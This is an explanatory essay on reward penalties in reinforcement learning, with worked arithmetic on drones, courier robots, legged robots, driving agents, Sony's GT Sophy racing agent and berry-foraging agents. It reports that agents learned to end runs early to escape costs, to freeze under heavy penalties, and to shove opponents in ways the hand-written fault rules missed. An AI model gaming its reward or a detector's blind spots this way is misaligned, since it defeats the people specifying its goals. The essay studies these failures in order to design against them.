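Rigley and colleagues tested the idea on simulated drones in three settings, with five grids for each. One drone delivered a defibrillator, one dropped aid in a disaster area, and one crossed a game reserve. For every grid, they compared one modelled reward function with five that a programmer had set by hand and tuned over successive attempts.

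- In the game reserve, the modelled reward led to no disturbance of wildlife in any grid. The hand-set rewards led to significantly more.
- In the disaster area, the modelled reward beat the average hand-set reward on total damage relieved in four grids out of five, but in some grids the best hand-set reward did better.
- For the defibrillator, the modelled reward only equalled the best hand-set one, which subtracted 1 point per step. The shortest route is best under either reward, so the shape of the survival curve made no difference.

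The comparison somewhat favours the models. Rigley and colleagues judged the drones by predicted damage, wildlife disturbance and expected survival, the quantities the modelled rewards were built to improve. The average for the hand-set rewards also includes the programmer's early attempts, which a designer would normally discard. One programmer did all the tuning, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

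Even so, the results vary a lot between hand-set rewards, which supports the complaint about intuition. A model can supply the relative sizes and likelihoods of different harms, but not how much harm a completed task is worth. Rigley and colleagues still chose the reward for reaching the destination by hand, using 50 in all three settings.

### Would an infinite penalty settle it?

If the agent has a completely safe option, an infinite penalty for injury has the same effect as a ban, and the designer doesn't need to choose a number. Any chance of injury makes an act's expected return minus infinity, so the agent picks the best of the acts that carry no risk.

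A robot among people rarely has an option with no risk of injury. Suppose a courier robot's short cut injures somebody on 2% of trips and the long way on 0.01%. Parking in the corridor injures somebody 0.001% of the time, because people can trip over the robot. Multiplying any of these chances by an infinite penalty gives the same infinite loss, so the robot has no reason to prefer either route, even though the short cut is 200 times as dangerous as the long way.

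Q-learning would also fail. The first injury would set the estimate for that action to minus infinity, and the next update would have to add infinity to it, which is undefined. An infinite ethical weight fails even in the civility game, where a safe option exists. The regimented and ethical policies both have a positive ethical return, so both would score infinity, and the agent would have no reason to use the bin every time.

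With a large finite penalty, riskier options still have larger expected losses. With perfect detection and no delay, a penalty of 1,000,000 gives expected losses of 20,000 for the short cut, 100 for the long way and 10 for parking. The courier avoids the short cut, but it takes the long way only if arriving that way is worth more than 90 points. If it is worth 20, the courier parks in the corridor and does not deliver the medicine.

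The penalty therefore has an upper limit as well as a lower one. In this example, the courier takes the long way if the penalty is between about 151 and 222,000, which leaves plenty of room for error. If the long way injured somebody on 1% of trips, the range would shrink to between 300 and about 2,000.

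## Why do heavy penalties and forced endings sometimes make behaviour worse?

A penalty that suits a trained robot can be too heavy for the same robot at the start of its training. Suppose the courier earns 100 points for a delivery and loses 1,000 for a crash, which ends the run. Without discounting, its expected return depends on its skill:

- Skilled courier, crashing on 1% of trips: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89
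- Beginner, crashing on 30% of trips: 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230

Standing still is worth 0, so the skilled courier should drive and the beginner does better by not moving.

### Freezing

Driving earns more reward than standing still only if the courier crashes on fewer than one trip in 11. Like the beginner at the junction, a courier that stands still gets no practice, so it never learns to crash that rarely.

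A penalty can be too light or too heavy for the same learner. In a simulation from *OptLayer* (2017), a robot that lost 20 points for a collision never learned to avoid obstacles. With a penalty of 1,000 points, it collided less, but it also explored less.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, trained cars with 12 reward designs in the CARLA simulator. One design gives −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. On the test routes, the car trained with it covered 1.5 metres on average and never reached its destination. It had 0.07 collisions per trip, compared with 0.20 for the researchers' own system, which finished 57% of its trips. The car that hardly moved therefore looks safer if collisions are the only measure. This is an extreme case, however, because the design gives no reward for driving, so even an expert could do no better than stand still.

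Penalties can also make a robot put off moving. The legged robot in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) receives its main reward at the end of the run. It receives penalties along the way, and these are larger while it walks. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking penalties that count as 10 points if the robot sets off now count as only 6 if it waits 50 steps. The designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target.

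### Raising the penalty in stages

One remedy, which Knox and colleagues suggested for driving, is to start with a low penalty and raise it during training. If the courier crashes on a fraction c of its trips, driving beats standing still as long as the penalty is below 100 × (1 − c) / c:

| Crash rate | Highest workable penalty |
|---|---|
| 30% | 233 |
| 20% | 400 |
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |

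The designer could start the penalty at 200, which gives the beginner an expected return of 10, and raise it to 800 once the crash rate has fallen to 10%. Tying these increases to the crash rate is safer than scheduling them by date. If the penalty reaches 1,000 on a set date while the courier still crashes on 15% of its trips, its expected return is −65 and it freezes anyway.

Robot designers use schedules that phase in penalties during training. In *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent first learns to follow a reference path with no collision penalty. The designers then introduce the penalty and gradually increase it. A drawback is that the critic, the network that estimates returns, has to learn from noisy targets because the value of the same crash keeps changing.

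*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) raised the chance of an ending during training instead of the size of a penalty. Its simulated four-legged robot with an arm can lose all its later reward when it breaks a limit, such as a speed limit. For most limits, the maximum chance of this rose from 5% to 25% over the first 60% of training, to keep the robot from settling early on overly cautious behaviour. The experiments compare robots trained with different limits, not with and without this increase, so they don't show how much it helped.

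Staging also penalises crashes least when the learner crashes most. This is acceptable in a simulator but not on a physical robot. *OptLayer* argues that robots learning in the real world need to respect their safety limits without ever having broken them.

### Ending the run to avoid further costs

Many designers subtract a point for every step to encourage speed. Suppose the courier is 50 steps from the ward, and a crash costs 20 points and ends the run. If it earns nothing for arriving, it has two choices:

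- Drive on: −50
- Crash now: −20

Suppose a self-driving courier is 50 steps from its destination. It loses 1 point per step, and a crash ends the run with a penalty of 20 points. Without discounting, crashing saves it 30 points. The designer can correct this with a crash penalty above 50 points or an arrival reward above 30. The discount factor also affects which choice is better. At 0.99, driving the remaining steps lowers the score by 39.5 points, so crashing is still better, but at 0.95 it lowers the score by only 18.5, so the courier should drive on.

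Heavy penalties and forced endings can make behaviour worse because the end of a run is worth zero unless the designer gives it another value. Zero is better than a series of losses and worse than a series of gains. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, isolates this effect. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the run. It should keep going in the version where every reward is +1, and stop at once in the version where every reward is −1.

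*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term "termination bias" for an agent's tendency to stop. Positive rewards produce the opposite problem, survival bias, because an agent rewarded at every step has a reason to delay finishing the task. The paper uses "reward bias" for such effects of the reward's sign, not for task-performance bias.

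*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) reports preliminary runs in which a simulated robot arm had to reach a target without touching two pillars. When a collision ended the run, an arm trained without an extra penalty for coming close to the pillars ended up colliding every time. The arm may have learned to collide in order to end the run, though Hao describes the result as a failure to learn.

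Colliding may also have improved the arm's score, judging by the reward function. In the final version, the arm loses 0.05 per step plus its distance from the target in metres, and it loses 0.2 for a collision. At 20 centimetres from the target, one more step loses 0.25, more than a collision. If the preliminary runs used the same weights, an arm that couldn't yet reach the target could lose less by hitting a pillar, which ended the run, than by continuing. A skilled arm would score better by reaching the target, which earned 5 points. Hao solved the problem by letting the run continue after a collision and subtracting 0.2 for every step inside a pillar.

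### Endings that cancel other penalties

An ending can also weaken penalties for conduct that has nothing to do with it. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues identified this problem in Constraints as Terminations, the method they used for their lunar robot. When the robot breaks a limit, the method cuts off its reward with a probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation. In expectation, this multiplies the reward for that step and every later one by 1 − δ:

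G = Σ γᵗ × (1 − δ₀)(1 − δ₁)…(1 − δₜ) × rₜ

δ is at most 0.25 for soft limits, such as the one on speed, and 1 for hard limits, such as the one against falling over.

The multiplier shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Suppose the robot can still earn 10 points for its task in the rest of the run, but will lose 16 for using power and moving jerkily. If it breaks a limit now and otherwise moves in the same way, its expected return changes as follows:

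| Choice | Task reward | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the limits | 10 | −16 | −6 |
| Break a soft limit (δ = 0.25) | 7.5 | −12 | −4.5 |
| Break a hard limit (δ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gains 1.5 points by breaking the soft limit and 6 by breaking the hard one, the limit that matters most.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues argue that the problem affects any penalty used with this method. Forceful movements tend to break limits and use a lot of power at the same time, so the penalty for power shrinks just when it is most needed. But a violation raises the total only if the rest of the run is worth less than zero. With penalties of 4 points instead of 16, a violation would lower the total from 6 to 4.5. The danger is therefore probably greatest early in training, when the robot earns little for its task.

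Their remedy is to use only rewards that are zero or higher. Instead of losing points for power, the robot earns a bonus for saving it. For the legs, the bonus per second is

0.5 × exp(−P / 450)

where P is the power in watts. The robot earns 0.5 at rest, 0.18 at 450 watts and 0.07 at 900 watts. Since no reward is negative, multiplying by 1 − δ can never raise the return.

The remedy brings back some of the risk of survival bias. A motionless robot earns the full bonuses for low power and smooth movement, a total of 1.15 points per second. Here the task is worth up to 5 points per second and training runs last 10 seconds, so idling is a poor choice. If the task reward were smaller, the robot might stand still.

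To measure how well the limits worked, the researchers ran 5,000 simulated robots for 10 seconds each on easy ground under lunar gravity. They compared the full system with a robot trained with the hard limits only. The figures are the share of time each robot spent beyond a soft limit:

| Limit | All limits | Hard limits only |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the body | 11.58% | 22.66% |
| Leg joints far from normal posture | 6.45% | 38.60% |
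| Turning force at the knee | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Foot slipping | 2.52% | 4.27% |

The full system never broke a hard limit. Most of the speeding happened because the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, and a robot at the speed limit of 0.25 metres per second needs the whole 10 seconds to cover that distance.

These results show that the limits changed the robot's behaviour, but not whether using only non-negative rewards helped, because the researchers didn't train a robot with ordinary penalties for comparison. The case for non-negative rewards rests on algebra, which is convincing, but it's still unclear how often penalties cause trouble in practice.

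### Forgotten penalties

An agent may forget what it learned from a penalty. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied this in deep Q-networks, which estimate Q-values with a neural network. These agents usually train on a memory of recent steps. Suppose the memory holds 10,000 steps. An agent that crashes once every 1,000 steps has about 10 crashes in memory. After it improves to one crash in 100,000 steps, the memory usually contains none. Further training can then change the network's estimates for dangerous states, with no examples to correct them, until the agent crashes again. A larger penalty doesn't help once the crashes have left the memory.

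Adventure Seeker is a simple game built to demonstrate the problem. A player moves left or right on a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. A deep Q-network soon learned to stay on the hill, but with more training it ended up always moving right and falling off the edge.

Their solution, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on two separate memories, one of states that came shortly before a catastrophe and one of safe states, and draws half its examples from each. Catastrophes are rare enough for the agent to keep all the dangerous examples. Each Q-learning update then aims for

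the usual target − λ × F(s′)

where s′ is the next state and λ sets the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40, so a state with a 50% danger estimate lost 20 points, while the hill never paid more than 1 point per step. The researchers raised λ from zero in stages and report that this made training more stable.

All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, a warning five steps ahead often came too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended it to 20 steps. They also tried replaying catastrophes more often without a fear network, but this agent did no better than the ordinary one.

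Results on Atari games varied. In Asteroids, the agents with fear scored higher and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, they also scored higher but died about as often, which suggests that they traded some of their added safety for points. These experiments are old and were run on games. The agent also still has to experience catastrophes to learn what to fear.

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much fear can lower the average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, the loss is no more than λ × ε. With λ at 0.5, the value for the Atari games, and 1% of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005. With λ at 40, it could be as much as 0.4, so the guarantee is of little use when the fear is strong.

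### A margin before the collision

A designer who knows where the danger is can directly penalize getting close to it. Hao did this with the robot arm, which could not observe the pillars and had to learn a safe route from its rewards. At each step within 80 millimetres of a pillar, the arm lost up to 1.5 points, losing more the closer it came. Hao compared this with a larger penalty for collisions. All the arms trained with pillars 30 millimetres in radius and were tested with both these and thicker ones. Success means reaching the target without a collision.

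| Reward function | Smallest gap | Success, 30 mm | Success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Collision penalty of 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Collision penalty of 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty of 0.2 plus closeness penalty | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Multiplying the collision penalty by 25 made almost no difference to the gap between the arm and the pillar, and multiplying it by 50 helped in only a few of the ten training runs. A collision penalty is zero everywhere outside the pillar, so a gap of one millimetre earns as much reward as a gap of fifty, and the shorter path scores higher overall. Hao acknowledges that an even larger penalty might have worked better. The closeness penalty had the drawback of lengthening the arm's path by about 19%.

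### Driving without a collision penalty

Distance alone is a poor guide to danger in driving. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement may be as far from the car as one about to step into the road. Huang and colleagues therefore used vision-language models, which process images and text together, to judge danger during training.

One model compares an overhead view of the traffic with two fixed sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. If a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcycle or animal in the front camera's image, a larger model looks at several recent frames and describes the risk in words. The system then scores how well the image matches that description. It combines the results into a safety score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the score by the top speed to get a target speed. The reward for speed is

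1 − |actual speed − target speed| / top speed

Suppose the top speed is 30 km/h and the score drops to 0.2 because a child is stepping into the road. The target speed is then 6 km/h. A car doing 24 km/h gets 0.4 for speed, while one doing 6 km/h gets 1. Further factors for steering and lane position multiply this reward. The reward therefore favours slowing down before the car hits anybody. The models play no part after training, so they don't slow the car's reactions.

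The system normally also has a large collision penalty. In one experiment, the researchers removed it and retrained three systems. Hitting a vehicle still ended the run, so the car lost its later rewards. Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no consequence, so only these collisions show what the cars learned without any punishment. In the table, ChatScene-PPO rewards smooth driving, and VLM-RL is an earlier system by the same team that uses only the two fixed sentences.

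| Measure | ChatScene-PPO | VLM-RL | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs with a vehicle collision | 81% | 17% | 23% |
| Training runs that hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 33% | 34% | 27% |
| Total such hits during training | 556 | 608 | 476 |
| Successful test trips | 47% | 40% | 50% |
| Average speed at collision in tests | 3.9 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 0.7 km/h |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models' judgement is enough to teach a car to anticipate danger. The low speed at collision gives this some support, because it suggests the car had usually braked before contact. VLM-RL was best at avoiding vehicles, which also fits their explanation because its sentences mention only cars.

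But DriveVLM-RL still hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist in more than a quarter of its late training runs. Its lead on this measure is also uncertain, because the total of 476 is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 176.

Restoring the penalty made little difference in the tests. The car had 0.20 collisions per trip with or without it, and its success rate rose from 50% to 57%, about two more trips out of 30. In four towns it had not trained in, even the version with the penalty completed only about 6% of its trips. The researchers want cars to learn safety without having to crash first, but their car hit hundreds of people in training, so it could only have learned this way in a simulator.

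## Can a penalty tell who is at fault?

If a robot registers a collision whenever its distance to a person reaches zero, it loses the same half point whether it drives into a patient or a patient steps backwards into it. This rarely matters in a quiet corridor, but it matters a great deal in motor racing, where cars run within inches of each other, some contact is normal, and officials punish only the driver they hold responsible.

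Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, describe GT Sophy, an agent that Sony's AI division built to race the best human players of the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo Sport*. In organised matches, human judges called stewards review each incident and decide which driver, if any, deserves a penalty. A penalised driver must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones of the track. The rules are ambiguous, and the stewards consider the context, including how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. The game gives the agent much less information about an incident, only a flag that shows when its car touches another.

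### The parts of GT Sophy's reward

GT Sophy acts ten times a second, and its reward at each step is a weighted sum of these amounts:

| Part | Amount before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or zero while off course |
| Leaving the course | −(seconds off course) × (speed in km/h)² |
| Touching a wall | −(seconds of contact) × (speed in km/h)² |
| Tyre slip | A penalty that grows with the amount and angle of the slip |
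| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative for metres lost |
| Any collision | −1 while touching another car |
| Rear-end collision | −(difference in velocity)² for each car hit from behind |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if a set of rules points to the agent |

The last penalty applies only at Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. Training for Sarthe also leaves out the penalty for tyre slip and multiplies the time off course by the speed instead of the speed squared.

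The passing reward applies to opponents from 40 metres ahead of the agent to 20 metres behind it. The designers added it because an agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. The agent loses as much for falling back as it gains for catching up, so it can't build up reward by passing the same car again and again, as the boat in CoastRunners did by hitting the same targets.

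The designers set the weights by hand, separately for each track. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025), in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*, describe a later agent that drives using a camera image and onboard sensors. Its reward borrows its racing terms from GT Sophy's, so it gives an idea of the proportions. The agent earns 1 point per metre of progress and 3 per metre gained on an opponent. For contact with another car, it loses 6 points plus half the square of the speed difference.

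A complete pass, from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead, therefore earns 180 points. An agent that runs into a car while travelling 5 metres per second faster than it loses 6 + 0.5 × 5² = 18.5 points per step of contact, if the formula measures speed in metres per second. The pass would offset almost ten such steps. A clean pass earns the same 180 points without the penalty, so hitting the other car is worthwhile only if the agent couldn't get past otherwise, or not until much later.

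### From timid to reckless

In their first tests against strong human players, the designers penalised the agent for every collision. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the resulting agent as sometimes overly cautious. It braked near opponents and gave way when they approached. Because it lost points even for collisions that other drivers caused, it did better by keeping away from anyone who might hit it. The team feared that human opponents would learn to exploit this. To demonstrate the effect, they trained an agent with very large collision penalties, and it pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

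The team then tried to penalise only the collisions the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to predict which car was to blame, but they didn't have enough labelled collisions. Instead they wrote rules by hand, using the few examples they had and their conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes, and the agent learned to hit opponents in ways the rules didn't cover. Wurman and colleagues report that their attempts to model blame more accurately led to driving that stewards and test drivers found much too aggressive. In an internal test just over a week before the first match against champions, the agents were pushing opponents out of the way, and the testers warned that officials would disqualify the agents from the match.

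In the time left, the team adopted the three collision penalties in the table. The first is small and applies to any contact. The other two add to it when the agent is probably at fault. The rear-end penalty depends on whether the other car is in front and on the difference between the two cars' velocities. On a straight, the unsporting rule penalizes hitting a car from behind or sideswiping it. In a bend, it penalizes any collision unless the opponent ran into the agent from behind.

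These rules are much cruder than a steward's judgement. For example, a tap at 2 metres per second in the middle of a bend might spin the other car off the track, while a bump at 5 metres per second on a straight might do no harm. Because the penalty uses the squared speed difference, the second contact counts about six times as much as the first. A steward who saw the outcomes would probably judge the first contact to be worse.

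### Why one penalty for all contact is not enough

An example shows why the designers needed more than one penalty. Suppose the agent enters a bend beside an opponent. Holding its line is legal and earns 4 points more than giving way, but it leads to contact 10% of the time. The agent is at fault 1% of the time and the opponent 9% of the time. The agent could also shove the opponent off the road, which always involves contact and earns 50 points more than driving fairly.

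No single penalty for all contact works, because it would have to be above 50 to stop the shoving and below 4 / 0.1 = 40 for the agent to hold its line.

A penalty that applied only when the agent was at fault could be anything between 50 and 400, provided that the rules always identified the guilty driver. Combining a small penalty of 20 for any contact with another 40 for contact that is the agent's fault also works:

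- Shoving the opponent costs 20 + 40 = 60 points, more than the 50 it gains.
- Holding the line costs 0.1 × 20 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.4 points on average, less than the 4 it gains.

Sony AI says that penalizing any contact prevents the agent from finding loopholes. In this example, the penalty would make a loophole unprofitable only if the loophole were worth less than 20 points. If the fault rules miss a certain kind of shove, the agent loses 20 points for the contact but still comes out 30 points ahead.

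The example also helps explain why the general penalty stopped making GT Sophy timid. The team gives two reasons: the agent had become better at driving close to other cars, and it trained against better-chosen opponents. Both reduce the risk of contact, which raises the penalty that the agent can tolerate:

| Contact when the agent holds its line | Highest penalty at which it still does so |
|---|---|
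| 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 5% | 80 |

With contact at 5%, a single penalty between 50 and 80 would be enough.

Training opponents had a large effect on how the agents raced. The designers trained five agents against each of three groups of opponents and raced them at Sarthe, in teams of four, against the final version of GT Sophy. Agents that trained with accident-prone opponents learned to avoid other cars altogether and were not very competitive. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions, because those drivers were too alike to prepare them for other opponents. A mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents gave the best results for both points and collisions.

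Racing only against copies of itself would not have prepared the agent for people either. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and if GT Sophy is following closely and hasn't learned to allow for this, it hits the car in front and is penalized. Wurman and colleagues point out that this doesn't happen in games such as chess and Go, where a player isn't penalized for an opponent's poor move.

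The researchers also removed the collision penalties to see what each contributed. Removing the penalty for any contact made the agents more aggressive, as did removing all three penalties. Test drivers and stewards judged both versions much too unsporting. This supports keeping the penalty for any contact, although the experiment counted "questionable collisions", which the researchers describe as only a rough guide to what stewards would punish.

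### The races of 2021

GT Sophy raced a team of four leading Japanese players on 2 July 2021 and again on 21 October. Each side entered four cars in each of three races. Cars earned from 1 to 10 points depending on where they finished, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double.

| | July | October |
|---|---|---|
| Points, GT Sophy | 70 | 104 |
| Points, humans | 86 | 52 |
| Contact infractions, GT Sophy | 2, and 1 warning | 2 |
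| Contact infractions, humans | 1 | 1, and 2 warnings |

The July infractions are from the whole event, and the October ones are from Sarthe, which had the most incidents. Both sides also received several smaller penalties at Sarthe for leaving the course.

The agents were too rough a week before the July event and too timid during it. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, the researchers say that at one point at Sarthe an agent slowed down and moved over to let a human pass. They also found that the agent started badly and could not use its speed when the next car was 50 to 70 metres ahead.

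The matches were 111 days apart, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). In that time the team enlarged the neural network, added training scenarios for the weaknesses they had found, improved the mix of opponents and made small changes to the rewards. In October, GT Sophy took the first two places in every race. One of its cars collided with a human driver's car in the first chicane at Sarthe, slid off the track and fell to last place, but still won.

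GT Sophy received two contact penalties in July and at least two in October, so the records don't show that it became a cleaner driver. They do suggest that it became much faster without driving less cleanly. Six races are too few to conclude more, though the human drivers received only half as many of the contact penalties in the table, one in July and one in October.

The team relied on both the reward and the choice of agent to keep GT Sophy's driving fair. Training produced thousands of versions of the agent, which differed slightly in skill and behaviour. The team narrowed them down with automatic tests, a human committee picked the most competitive and best-behaved ones, and test drivers reported how it felt to race them. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team used a version that drove acceptably in traffic, then switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

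One of Nature's reviewers objected to this much human guidance, and another suggested that etiquette simply meant a ban on certain collisions. The researchers replied that the criteria for acceptable contact were imprecise and depended on context, so people had to be involved. The selection process supports their answer, because they would not have needed a committee to check for sportsmanship afterwards if the reward had fully captured it.

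### A language model writes the reward

Several years of work went into GT Sophy's reward. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tried to replace most of it with a written instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Their system works in rounds:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and a list of the game's variables. It writes ten reward functions as computer code, each a weighted sum of several parts.
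2. A filter keeps the five that agree best with earlier judgements about which of two agents drove better.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one agent on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of agents using video and driving data. A statistical model turns the ten verdicts into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best agent and comments on its driving. The comment, the reward code and the training record go into the language model's next prompt.

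The filter scores each reward function by

σ = (2P − N) / N

where N is the number of earlier judgements and P is the number with which the reward function agrees. Agreeing with 8 out of 10 gives a score of 0.6, and agreeing with half gives zero. In practice the filter probably did little. It needed about 100 judgements to predict clearly better than chance, and a run of four rounds produced only 40.

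The researchers ran the whole system ten times and trained a final agent at full length on each resulting reward. For comparison, they ran Text2Reward, an earlier method that writes one reward function per round and relies on human comments. They also ran a version of their own system in which a language model supplied the comments. The agents started in last place and drove four laps on one track against 19 built-in drivers.

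To pass the sportsmanship test, an agent had to limit the time it spent touching other cars and the time it spent off the course. Each limit was the longest time recorded by any of five GT Sophy agents. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

| | Full system | Text2Reward | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
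| Runs that beat GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Distance to the first car, best agent | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The expert has more than 25 years' experience with the series and ranks in the top 5% of players, but is not a champion. A smaller distance is better, so the best automatically designed agent beat both GT Sophy and the expert. But it was the best of ten runs, and seven of the ten did not beat GT Sophy's average finishing position.

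The human comments seem to have affected the agents' conduct most. Without them, seven runs out of ten broke a limit on contact or on leaving the course, even with the same instruction and judging model. Useful comments might not have required a person, because the prompt for the automatic comments barred the language model from saying whether any behaviour was good or bad. The comments passed to the next round may therefore have described the agents' faults neutrally.

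### How much sportsmanship survived

Ma and colleagues sorted the parts of 200 generated reward functions into categories. All 200 functions rewarded progress, discouraged collisions and penalised leaving the track, and 59% rewarded overtaking without contact. None of the ten most common categories involved working out who had caused a collision. GT Sophy's current reward still depends partly on who is at fault. It combines a constant penalty for any contact with a second penalty that applies if GT Sophy's car is at fault and grows with the square of the speed difference.

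The language model turned "good sportsmanship" into avoiding contact and staying on the track, and the researchers' test measured the same two things. They acknowledge that both are stand-ins for what human judges usually assess. An agent that blocks opponents aggressively without touching them would pass. A long scrape caused by another driver's mistake could make an agent fail, while a short, deliberate shove adds very little to the contact total.

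In the 2021 experiments, agents that had trained only with the game's built-in drivers often collided when they met other opponents. Staying within the limits against 19 built-in drivers is therefore not much evidence of how an agent would treat people. The vision-based driver by Lee and colleagues also faced only built-in opponents, and at Sarthe it spent more time in contact with other cars than a human champion did in the same test.

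The vision-language model was reasonably good at picking which agent drove better overall. Its choices matched those of people who knew the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. With video alone, this fell to 63%, so the model depended heavily on the driving data. Such a model might be able to supply the collision labels that the GT Sophy team lacked in 2021, but the researchers used it to compare whole drives, not to assign blame.

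They also found that a reward function can closely match their best one and still lead to worse conduct. They adjusted the weights of two poor reward functions until the rewards correlated almost perfectly with those of their best function, then retrained the agents. One agent improved, but the other collided more, although it finished higher.

### False alarms and missed offences

A fault detector can raise a false alarm, penalising conduct that the rules allow, so the agent learns to avoid that conduct. It can also miss a forbidden act, so the agent keeps doing it whenever that increases its reward.

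In the racing example, the combined penalties for holding the line averaged 2.4 points. Suppose the fault rules wrongly blame the agent for half of the collisions its opponents cause. The average penalty then rises to 0.1 × 20 + 0.055 × 40 = 4.2 points. Holding the line gains only 4 points, so the agent gives way, although it has done nothing wrong. A missed fault has the opposite effect, because the agent comes out 30 points ahead when the rules overlook its shove.

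Raising the penalty for fault punishes the agent more for collisions wrongly blamed on it and does nothing about the collisions the detector misses. Raising the penalty for any contact discourages every kind of shove, but also discourages close driving. Only better detection reduces both kinds of error, and it is hard to achieve because the error rate doesn't stay where the designer first measured it. During training, the agent can learn to cause the kinds of collision the detector misses, so a set of rules might classify 95% of ordinary collisions correctly and still fail on most of the trained agent's. The moral classifiers in the text games also made both kinds of error, but the GT Sophy team saw their agents learn to exploit the misses.

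A hospital robot would have the same problem. If it loses half a point whenever somebody bumps into it, it has a reason to back away from anyone who comes close, and visitors in a hurry may learn to clear the corridor by walking straight at it. If the penalty applies only when the robot is moving faster than the person it touches, the robot can stop suddenly in front of a patient on crutches and receive no penalty when she runs into it.

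## Does it help when other agents punish a taboo?

GT Sophy's designers had to specify in advance which kinds of contact to penalize. People often learn rules from others who object when somebody breaks one. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, tested whether artificial agents can learn a useful taboo this way, and whether an additional taboo with no purpose would help or hinder them.

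### A berry that does harm later

Eight agents at a time look for berries in a small two-dimensional world. The berries come in 24 colours and regrow so quickly that the agents hardly compete for them. Eating a berry earns 4 points, but an agent that eats a poisonous pink berry earns only 1 point per berry from 100 steps later. A run lasts 1,000 steps.

Suppose an agent eats a berry every ten steps and takes a pink one at step 200. From step 300 onwards it loses 3 points on each of about 70 berries, or about 210 points. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, that loss is equivalent to about 11 points at the moment of eating. This is more than the 4 points the berry earns, so an agent that knew about the poison would not eat it.

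The hard part for an agent is linking the pink berry to the later drop in rewards. By the time the rewards drop, the agent has eaten about ten other berries and perhaps met several other agents, and any of these could be the cause. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Training on stretches of 100 steps probably made the link even harder to find, because a pink berry and its first ill effect would hardly ever fall in the same stretch.

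### Marks and beams

Each agent can fire a beam at a neighbour. Normally the shooter loses 20 points for a hit and the target loses 35. If a berry is taboo, the other agents see any agent that eats it change colour. An agent that hits one marked in this way collects 35 points, for a net gain of 15 after the usual loss of 20, and the mark disappears. The other agents therefore punish violations that the environment detects.

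The offender can't see its own mark, so it has to learn from being hit. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) explain in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, an earlier draft of the paper, that seeing the mark would make the credit-assignment problem trivial. A hit five steps after the berry lowers the return by about 33 points. The punishment comes much earlier than the poison and, in the example above, is three times as heavy. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of timing and severity.

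Under these payoffs, firing is worthwhile only if the chance that the target is marked is above 20/35, or 57%, so an agent that fires at everybody loses points. Ignoring the poison, eating the forbidden berry is worthwhile until the chance of punishment reaches 4/35, or about one in nine, so while the agents are still poor shots, they give one another little reason to avoid it.

Every punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, the value of five healthy berries. In the example, though, preventing one poisoning saves 210 points, slightly more than the group loses from ten punishments.

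### Three sets of rules

Köster and colleagues trained separate populations of 12 agents, drawing eight for each run. Five populations had no taboo, 15 had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and 15 had that taboo and another on a harmless berry. The researchers call the extra taboo a "silly rule". They published the main results as curves over about a billion steps of training, which show this pattern:

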